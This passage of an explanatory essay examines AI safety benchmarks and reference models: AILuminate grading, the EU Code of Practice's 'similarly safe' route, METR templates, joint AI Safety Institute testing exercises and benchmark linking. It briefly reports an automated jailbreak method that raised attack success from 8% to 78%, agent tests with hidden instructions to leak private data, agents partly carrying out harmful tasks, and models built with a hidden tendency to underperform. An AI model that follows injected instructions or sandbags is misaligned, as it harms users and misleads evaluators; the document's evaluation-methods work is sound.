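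Gemma 2 9B is small enough to qualify as a reference model, and its grade of "Very Good" means that it had at most half as many violations as the reference. The other small model must therefore have set the reference rate. If MLCommons had used the better of the two models instead of the worse, the reference rate would have been at most half as high, and the model that set the actual reference would have been graded "Fair" or "Poor". MLCommons chose the lenient rule so that at least two accessible systems would always be graded "Good" or better. This is a sensible aim for a grading scale, but it is unrelated to how much harm is tolerable.

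MLCommons describes the grade "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the minimum acceptable level in another. Test results can establish that a model's safety is competitive, but calling that the minimum acceptable level would require someone to decide that the reference models are safe enough. MLCommons selects those models only for being better than other small models.

A French version followed in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for only three systems. It names three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the criteria but have no grades to compare because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

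More models have been tested since then. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 across AILuminate and its sister benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several frontier models were "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, but that every model became less safe under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons tests resistance to jailbreaks with a separate benchmark, which it had planned to release in full in the first quarter of 2026. In a mid-2026 MLCommons overview, the benchmark was still a draft, version 0.5. MLCommons warns in its notes on the draft that the evaluator's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and it publishes the results without naming the models.

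### Frozen and renewed references

MLCommons intends to update its reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the best small models to improve, which would raise the standard for everyone. Each official score applies to a specific version of the benchmark, and anyone who publishes a score from a withdrawn version must label it obsolete.

Updating the reference model is the right policy for someone choosing a chatbot today. If free models that run on a single computer now give half as many harmful answers as they used to, a buyer should know that a product has fallen behind them. Also, once nearly all systems were rated "Very Good" against a fixed reference, the grades would no longer distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

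Renewing the reference makes it hard to see change over time. If a company's grade falls from "Good" to "Fair", its product may have become worse or its competitors may have become better. If every system improves at the same rate, the grades stay the same. A contract or law that required a "Good" grade would also become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

Prompts need renewing too, whether or not the reference changes, because developers may train on old ones and attackers invent new tricks. A frozen reference helps keep grades comparable when the prompts change. Suppose MLCommons introduces harder prompts, and the reference's violation rate doubles from 4% to 8% while the company's chatbot's doubles from 5% to 10%. The chatbot still has 1.25 times as many violations as the reference, so its grade is the same on both versions. This works only if the new prompts raise both rates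 by the same proportion. PRISM Eval, a company that ran a pilot study for MLCommons, found that jailbreaks that worked on one system were often less effective on others.

MLCommons could get most of both benefits by running the original two reference models on every new version and publishing a second grade against them. This would cost little because the models are small and their files do not change. The current grade would help buyers, and the second would show whether chatbots in general were getting safer.

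Renewing the reference makes a test of dangerous capabilities more lenient, whereas AILuminate's reference gets stricter as small models learn to refuse more harmful requests. If a new model must be no better at hacking than the best existing one, every advance in hacking raises the limit for the next model. The ten successive releases that each added 10% to the risk would all have come close to passing such a test. The case for freezing the reference is therefore stronger for capability tests, at least until someone has shown that a more capable model is also acceptable.

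### What AILuminate leaves out

A high AILuminate grade is weak evidence about whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The benchmark tests a chatbot with its safeguards on, so it does not measure capability. A very capable model that nearly always refuses and a model too weak to help anyone can both be graded "Very Good". MLCommons accepts that a system could do well by never giving a useful answer, though it considers such systems rare. In a separate pilot with images, Ghosh and colleagues found open models that seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request.

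The reference comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If a frontier model and a small one both have a violation rate of 4%, they get the same grade, even though the frontier model's harmful answers could be far more useful to a criminal. The evaluator only decides whether an answer is a violation, so a working recipe for a poison counts the same as a remark that poisoning someone sounds like a good idea. Ghosh and colleagues mention a graduated scale as a possible improvement.

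The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a chatbot gives forbidden help on 10% of the weapons prompts and makes no other mistakes. It would have 100 violations in 12,000 answers, or 0.8%, and would be graded "Very Good" against a reference rate of 4%. Its separate grade for weapons would reveal the problem, but MLCommons designed the overall grade for people without technical training who need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to release a system.

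Determined attackers would also succeed much more often than AILuminate's imaginary users. In its pilot study, PRISM Eval used an automated method that repeatedly revises a prompt, which raised the prompt's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An attacker could retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing altogether, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MLCommons has been fairly open about these limits. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the developers of AILuminate's predecessor collected the flaws that could give users a false sense of safety. AILuminate has its own version of this list, which includes the risk that the prompts do not reflect real use. The list gives three possible remedies for this risk, such as taking prompts from real users, but MLCommons had adopted none of them. Ghosh and colleagues also say they did not develop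 the list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

### Safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. It names four catastrophic risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Normally a signatory must fully assess a model before releasing it in the EU.

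Appendix 2 lets a developer skip some of the work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer must make this comparison separately for each risk. For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the same trained parameters with weaker safeguards or additional tools would need their own comparison.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions. The first is that either it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, its risks were judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the developer's report on it.

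The first alternative is generous because it requires no assessment under the Code. On the day of publication, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, so all three meet the first condition automatically. The second alternative is stricter and probably prevents drift through a series of small steps. A model that passed by comparison has usually not undergone parts of the full assessment, so it cannot serve as the reference for the next model. The developer must instead use a model that was assessed in full or one that predates the Code.

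The second condition is that the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. It needs to know about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and what the model can do in practice with the tools and access it has. The Code assumes that developers have this visibility into their own models. It assumes the same of another company's model only if the developer has everything needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

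This strongly favours a company's own models. If Anthropic wanted to use GPT-6.2 Astra as its reference, it could not rely on the assumption, because it would not have the parameters. The Code does not strictly rule out such a reference, but Anthropic would have to show that it had learned enough from OpenAI's system card and from querying the model. An open-weight model is a better candidate because its parameters are public, but a company using it may still lack other information, such as how the model was trained.

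The competitor clauses in companies' own policies can lead a developer to rely on guesses about a rival's safeguards. The Code's condition largely prevents this, but it also gives an advantage to established companies, which have older models to use as references. A new company with no assessed model of its own must find a suitable open-weight model or do the full assessment.

The third condition is that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For models from before the Code, this is the main protection against using an unsafe model as the reference. If researchers showed that one of the 2025 models gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, it would no longer qualify as a reference model, despite its early release date.

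### When a new model is similarly safe

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after working through the possible risks, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. An ordinary chatbot and a version that can operate a computer for hours may have the same knowledge of hacking, but only the second could carry out an attack unattended.

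The developer then runs lightweight benchmarks of both general capability and capability related to the particular risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Because the benchmarks cover general capability, the route is mostly limited to smaller or cheaper models. A new flagship would normally beat its predecessor on at least one benchmark. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos presents this clause as one of several that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

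Finally, the developer must not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. A model that has the same scores as the reference model but refuses harmful requests less reliably would fail this condition.

The developer has to allow for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure for this margin. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a biology test and the new model scores 59, and each score could be wrong by 2 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference could be wrong by about 2.8 points, so the new model could still be almost 2 points better. The developer could be reasonably sure that the new model is no better than the reference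 only if it scored 57 or less.

Now take a company with a large model that has passed the full assessment for every risk. The company develops a smaller model and trains it intensively on programming. These are the invented scores, with the same possible errors of 2 points:

| Test | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 80 | 74 |
| Biology laboratory problems | 50 | 41 |
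| Hacking challenges | 30 | 38 |

The new model could qualify for biological risk. It scores well below the reference model on both relevant tests, and the company keeps the same refusals and filters and foresees no new way to misuse the model's knowledge of biology. The new model fails for cyber offence because its hacking score is 8 points higher than the reference model's. If the company sells it as an agent that works alone on a user's computer, it may also fail the condition about new ways to cause harm.

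### What a developer gains, and when it loses it

Skipping outside testing saves the most work. Normally the company would have to find qualified independent evaluators and give them suitable access, information and time (the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations). The company in the example could skip outside testing for biology but would still need outside evaluators for cyber offence.

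The Code also exempts developers from having to publish a summary of their report on a similarly safe model. A developer probably could not claim this exemption for a model that qualified as similarly safe only on biological risk, because the report covers the other risks too. But if a model qualified on every risk, the public might never learn that the developer had relied on a comparison or which reference model it had used, and outsiders would then be unable to check that choice.

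METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply the provision. Under the draft, the developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, except for any model that is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk. The developer also need not give outside evaluators access to such a model after release.

A reference model can lose its status. Suppose the company releases its smaller model in January, and in March researchers discover that the reference model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company has six months to find another safe reference model that the smaller one matches, or to complete all the work it skipped. The smaller model could therefore stay on the market until September without any outside test of its biological capabilities, even though the main reason for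 considering it safe no longer held. Six months is a long time in frontier development, given that Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. The grace period seems more reasonable for a reference model that lost its status on a technicality than for one that turned out to be dangerous.

### METR's template and the rail principle

A developer far behind the frontier may want a simpler test that does not require access to another developer's model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies, uses published scores as the reference. A company counts as "pre-frontier" while its models stay below limits on general and risk-related benchmarks and have no special training on chemical or biological data. Once a model reaches any limit, the company must start more intensive evaluations and prepare stronger safeguards.

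METR leaves the limits blank but lists other models' scores as a guide. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-bench, another biology test, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. METR suggests setting the limits well below the scores of both the experts and the models, and gives the frontier of early 2024 as an example of the standard.

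Published scores are easy to use, but they hide differences in method. The two models' ProtocolQA scores come from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, while their BioLP-bench scores come from single attempts. A company that asked its own model each ProtocolQA question only once could get a lower score for that reason alone and wrongly conclude that the model was safely below the limit. Leaving a wide gap, as METR advises, reduces this risk.

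The template's reference is fixed until the company revises it, so the limits do not rise as the frontier advances. The drawback is that more developers will exceed them over time. Since gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in biology, even a company that only builds on existing open models may no longer count as pre-frontier. That is inconvenient for small companies, but the limits are intended to work this way, because the danger from a given capability does not disappear when more models have it.

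Under the European transport rule of "globally at least as good", a railway that wants a new signalling system would have to compare the system's safety with that of similar existing ones. If "globally" refers to total risk, the new system could be somewhat worse for track workers if it were better for passengers by a larger amount. The Code does not allow such trade-offs, so the AI company in the example cannot use its model's weakness in biology to excuse its strength in hacking.

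Railways have two advantages that AI developers lack. A railway can judge an existing system by years of accident records, whereas a developer has mostly test scores and perhaps a few months of use. A railway also usually removes its old signals when it installs new ones, so the total risk stays about the same if the new system is just as safe. A new AI model is often added to the models already in use, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is exactly as safe as its reference.

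## Testing one public model in several laboratories

AILuminate and the EU's Code of Practice use a reference model to judge other models. Testers can also use a reference model to check their own methods. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories test the same model separately and compare their results.

Suppose a laboratory's score *y* has three parts: the score *m* that the model would get on a perfectly run test, an error *b* from the laboratory's methods, and an error *e* from chance. Two laboratories that test the same model then get

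*y*₁ = *m* + *b*₁ + *e*₁ and *y*₂ = *m* + *b*₂ + *e*₂.

Subtracting one laboratory's result from the other's removes *m* and leaves (*b*₁ − *b*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂). Repeated runs shrink the chance errors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, leaving mostly the difference in methods, *b*₁ − *b*₂. But if both laboratories make the same mistake, the subtraction removes that too, and neither will notice it.

Laboratories can download the same model file and still get different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies that test AI, lists choices that can affect results, including the exact version of the model and the benchmark, the hosting service or hardware, the temperature, the limit on the length of answers, the prompts and the scoring method. Another is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A model with 405 billion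 parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits. A laboratory with less hardware may use the smaller version, which can give slightly different answers.

### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two software platforms and met weekly to compare notes. They knew that the best models had probably saturated some of the benchmarks, but they wanted to study joint testing rather than the model.

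| Institute | GSM8K (accuracy) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K is a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their results differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on the length of the model's output.

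Either of these can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. A model might correctly work out that a farmer has 42 sheep but reach the length limit before it writes the final line. Or it might write "42 sheep" when the software accepts only "42". All three teams wanted to measure how often the model solved the problems, and Singapore's original figure measured this incorrectly, so it was right to replace it. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American results, which the British team's different worked examples may partly explain.

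SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the correct answer is "King Harold Godwinson" and the model writes "Harold", precision is 1, recall is one third and F1 is 0.5.

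The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, though neither team made a mistake. The British team measured how well the model does when someone simply asks it a question. The American team had spent time improving its prompts for this benchmark, so its score was closer to the best the model can do. An average of the two scores would measure neither. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually more useful, since an attacker may put in the same effort. The British score is a better guide to how often an ordinary user will get an invented answer. The American team also changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the gap does not show how much each contributed.

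Before the teams compared their work, the gaps on the two benchmarks would have looked much alike. They could tell an error from a difference in purpose only because they had each other's code, prompts and transcripts. Developers who publish only their scores do not give outsiders this material. The network suggested that testers in future exercises register their methods in advance.

The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages.

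### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, looked at languages more closely. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the English set had 699 prompts: 400 from AILuminate, 251 that attempted to override the model's instructions, and 48 from a Japanese dataset on private and sensitive information.

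Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones, using the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeats were the closest part of the exercise to a true interlaboratory comparison, but Vij and colleagues don't say in their methodological findings how closely the results matched Singapore's. They also describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, although Mistral Large is several times bigger. Anyone repeating the work would need to know the exact version of each model file.

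On average, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and both models were worst at resisting jailbreaks.

A third language model judged all the answers, and people from the institutes checked its verdicts. They disagreed with it on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The model accepted these answers because of the warning.

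The Japanese institute published a breakdown for the 400 AILuminate prompts:

| | Unacceptable answers found by people | Also caught by the automated judge | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The automated judge raised no false alarms, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. Human reviewers found 2.7 times as many unacceptable answers from Model 1 as from Model 2, while the automated judge flagged 3.7 times as many. MLCommons uses a different evaluator for its own grades, but the example shows a weakness in grading one model relative to another. The ratio of the two models' violation rates is accurate only if the judge misses the same share of unacceptable answers for both.

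Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. The Korean institute's four reviewers sometimes disagreed considerably, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. French and English reviewers reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The Canadian reviewers found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired in Canada. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for such studies, which covers whether researchers allowed for disagreement among their reviewers and recorded how the reviewers were chosen.

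The reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and what the automated judge had decided. This may have pulled their verdicts towards the judge's, in which case the true rate of disagreement was higher. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet.

The UK led a smaller, cybersecurity part of the exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This part used two hacking benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. After the trouble with GSM8K, the members agreed on all the prompts before they started, which saved time later.

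### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The institutes did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same ones.

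One part, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the user made an innocent request but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. Each language had only 156 tasks, and Singapore ran each model once per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

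Two language models served as judges this time. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%. An agent's actions are harder to judge than a single answer. Some agents started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automated judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

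The UK led the other part, on cybersecurity. British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They started from a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then changed some settings to see which affected the results.

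Most of the settings the teams varied mattered surprisingly little. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on the success rate. Doubling the token limit to 5 million let Model E solve almost no more tasks, even though it had run into the original limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. It had been using up its tokens on approaches that didn't work. UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so testers should check the limit for each benchmark with a comparable model.

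Temperature affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues say that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F did not, but UK AISI's summary gives the reverse. One account must have the labels switched, and outsiders cannot find out which by running the models because they do not know what the models are.

The teams also looked at how many attempts a laboratory should make. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Individual tasks were still unpredictable. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. Laboratories therefore have to agree on how to count repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

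1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Two laboratories could correctly report different figures from the same transcripts if one gives the average success rate, such as 30%, and the other gives the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, such as 97%. The average is a better guide to the model's reliability. The chance of at least one success matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly without being caught.

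### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A joint exercise is an interlaboratory comparison only if several laboratories run the same test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to compile 29 records, one for each member's role in each exercise. They found that four of the ten participants ran models in the second exercise, and six of nine did in the third. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it.

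Kenya's institute reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth cannot fully explain why some countries have no such record.

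Adan and colleagues argue that taking part does not give an institute the means to evaluate models independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but do not claim the division of work caused this. Their evidence comes from documents, which may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen their roles.

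Dividing up the work makes sense when the aim is to cover many languages, since a Kenyan institute can judge Kiswahili answers better than a Singaporean one. But it is a weaker check on methods. If one laboratory runs all the tests, there is no second result to help reveal a parsing error like the one on GSM8K. The pilot had the simplest tests and the fewest participants, but it is still the clearest comparison of the three exercises because three teams ran the same benchmarks and published their figures side by side. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise.

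An institute with little computing power can still take part if the reference model is small. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in six languages. The whole process, including translation and automated judging, took about two hours on a consumer computer.

### Agreement and risk

When several laboratories get the same result, the result is less likely to depend on who ran the test. This agreement supports the premise that two developers' tests were the same. If the laboratories worked equally hard to draw out the model's abilities, it also gives some support to the premise about elicitation. It does not show that the test measures risk.

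In the Llama study, one group of prompts asked the model to reproduce copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. The model did so in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Many laboratories could run this test, get the same scores and wrongly conclude that the model's copyright safeguards work best in Yoruba. The researchers left these prompts out of their results.

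The pass rates for agents have the opposite problem. An agent could fail an innocent task because it sent someone's password to a stranger or because it couldn't use its tools. In English, agents had execution failures on about 30% of the innocent tasks. A less competent agent can therefore get a lower safety score without being more dangerous.

Laboratories that share software can also share its faults. In the third exercise's cybersecurity tests, the teams used a common version of Cybench, and the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI thinks the teams may therefore have underestimated the success rates. Such faults would lower every laboratory's score alike, so the scores could agree closely and all be too low. Common software prevents accidental differences like the one on GSM8K, but it also removes the independence that exposed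 that error. It would be sensible for most laboratories to use the common version and for at least one to build its own. Researchers can also build models with a known property, such as a hidden tendency to underperform, to check whether a test detects it.

Even when laboratories agree about one model for the right reasons, they may disagree about the next. Suppose one laboratory cuts off answers at 500 words and another has no limit. If the reference model writes briefly, both might score it at 80%. A new model that reasons at length might score 70% at the first laboratory and 85% at the second. The temperature results suggest this is a real concern, since the same change in settings affected one model and not the other. A laboratory therefore can't measure its error on Llama once and subtract it from every later score. It would have to repeat the check with several reference models, including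 some that behave like the models it wants to test.

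## Placing models from different developers on one scale

The institutes in the pilot could compare their scores because all three ran the same tests on the same model. Two developers with private tests and private models have neither in common. Exam boards face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Suppose Anna and Ben each score 70%, but on different maths papers. If other pupils sat both papers and averaged 60% on Anna's but only 40% on Ben's, then Ben's paper was harder and he is probably the better mathematician. Statisticians call this method of comparison linking. A public model can take the place of the pupils who sat both papers, because every developer can run it on its own private test.

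The usual method for linking exams is item response theory, which estimates both the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes in its *Methodology* how it uses this method with AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams.

### The Rosetta Stone equation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version that Epoch's index grew from. They work at Epoch and at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

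score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. With a higher slope, scores rise faster as capability increases.

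Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 existing scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete grid. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models do little to connect one benchmark to another. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

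They checked the result with ten-fold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. They report an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and a mean squared error of 0.0098, which means a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. That is a large error for one score, but it matters less for a model with twenty scores than for a model with four.

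The estimates also seem fairly stable. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

Unlike classical item response theory, the equation uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because developers often don't publish results for single questions. As a result, if someone splits a benchmark into two halves and enters them separately, the benchmark counts twice.

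A more serious worry is that developers may train for the benchmarks they tend to report. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that large developers had reported with ones they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. One model could still show a large effect even if the average across many models is small. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite it had chosen in advance, which included unpublished tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report it performed about as well as models that were two months old.

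### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The scores alone cannot determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences *C* − *D* unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Temperature scales have the same freedom, which is why Celsius needed two reference points, the freezing and boiling points of water.

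Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a set of common-sense questions called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch instead sets two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The current index also gives a range of uncertainty for each model except the two anchors, whose scores are fixed by definition. Uncertainty about the anchors is included in the other models' ranges. Suppose new results widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%. The index still sets that gap at 20 points, so each point now represents more capability, and a model that was 10 points above GPT-5 drops to about 9 points above it, even though the model hasn't changed. Epoch AI may also revisit the anchors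 as new models and benchmarks come in, according to its *FAQ*. A policy that uses an index score should therefore record which edition of the index it came from.

In Epoch's example, WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. So a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

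CAISI's unit has a more direct meaning, because each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI fits a simpler statistical model to individual questions, with the same slope for all of them. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

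### Linking a private test

Suppose a developer has written a secret test of 100 virology problems and wants to place its new model on a public scale. It also gives the test to an open-weight reference model that other testers have placed at *C* = 0. The reference model scores 27%, and the new model scores 73%. Assume for now that the test's slope is 1.

To get from a score *s* back to a distance on the scale, the developer reverses the logistic function:

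*C* − *D* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

For the reference, ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the test's difficulty is one unit above the reference, at *D* = 1. For the new model, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, which puts it one unit above the test, at *C* = 2.

A rival can do the same with its own secret test. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on that test and the rival's model scores 82%. This puts the test's difficulty at 0 and the rival's model at about 1.5. The rival's model is less capable than the first company's, and it scored higher because its test was easier. Each company only had to run the same public reference model and publish two scores, without showing anyone its questions or its own model.

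The method is sensitive to errors in the reference's score. *D* is 1.27 if the reference should have scored 22% on the first developer's test, and 0.75 if it should have scored 32%. An error of 5 points therefore moves the difficulty by about 0.25, and the new model's place on the scale moves with it. Errors of this size are common. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 27% has a standard error of about 4.4 points from chance alone.

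Comparing the two companies' models involves four scores, each with its own error. The gap between the models is 0.5, and its standard error is about 0.46 if both tests have 100 questions, so the developers could not yet say with confidence whose model was more capable. Using 400 questions per test would halve the standard error to about 0.23.

A reference that fails nearly every question is much worse. The table shows the difficulty the developer would infer from different results, again with a slope of 1.

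| Questions the reference gets right, out of 100 | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 27 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | No upper limit |

If one lucky answer raised the reference model's score from 1 to 2 correct answers, the estimated difficulty would fall by 0.7. If the reference model gets no answers right, we can tell that the test is too hard for it, but not by how much. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the underlying trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range but measure each part of it less precisely.

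Multiple-choice tests reach this limit sooner because, as Epoch AI notes, random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options. If the virology test used such questions, a reference scoring 27% would barely beat guessing, and the estimate of *D* = 1 would be wrong.

To deal with uninformative scores, Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. This is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, since the hardest tests matter most and an old open-weight reference model may fail them completely. Developers would have to replace the reference model periodically with a more capable one, and run both models on the same tests to keep the scale continuous.

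### A second reference for the slope

The example assumed a slope of 1, but a developer with a new test would not know its slope. With one reference, the results of 27% and 73% fit many different slopes:

| If the slope is | Difficulty | New model's capability | A second reference at *C* = 1 would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
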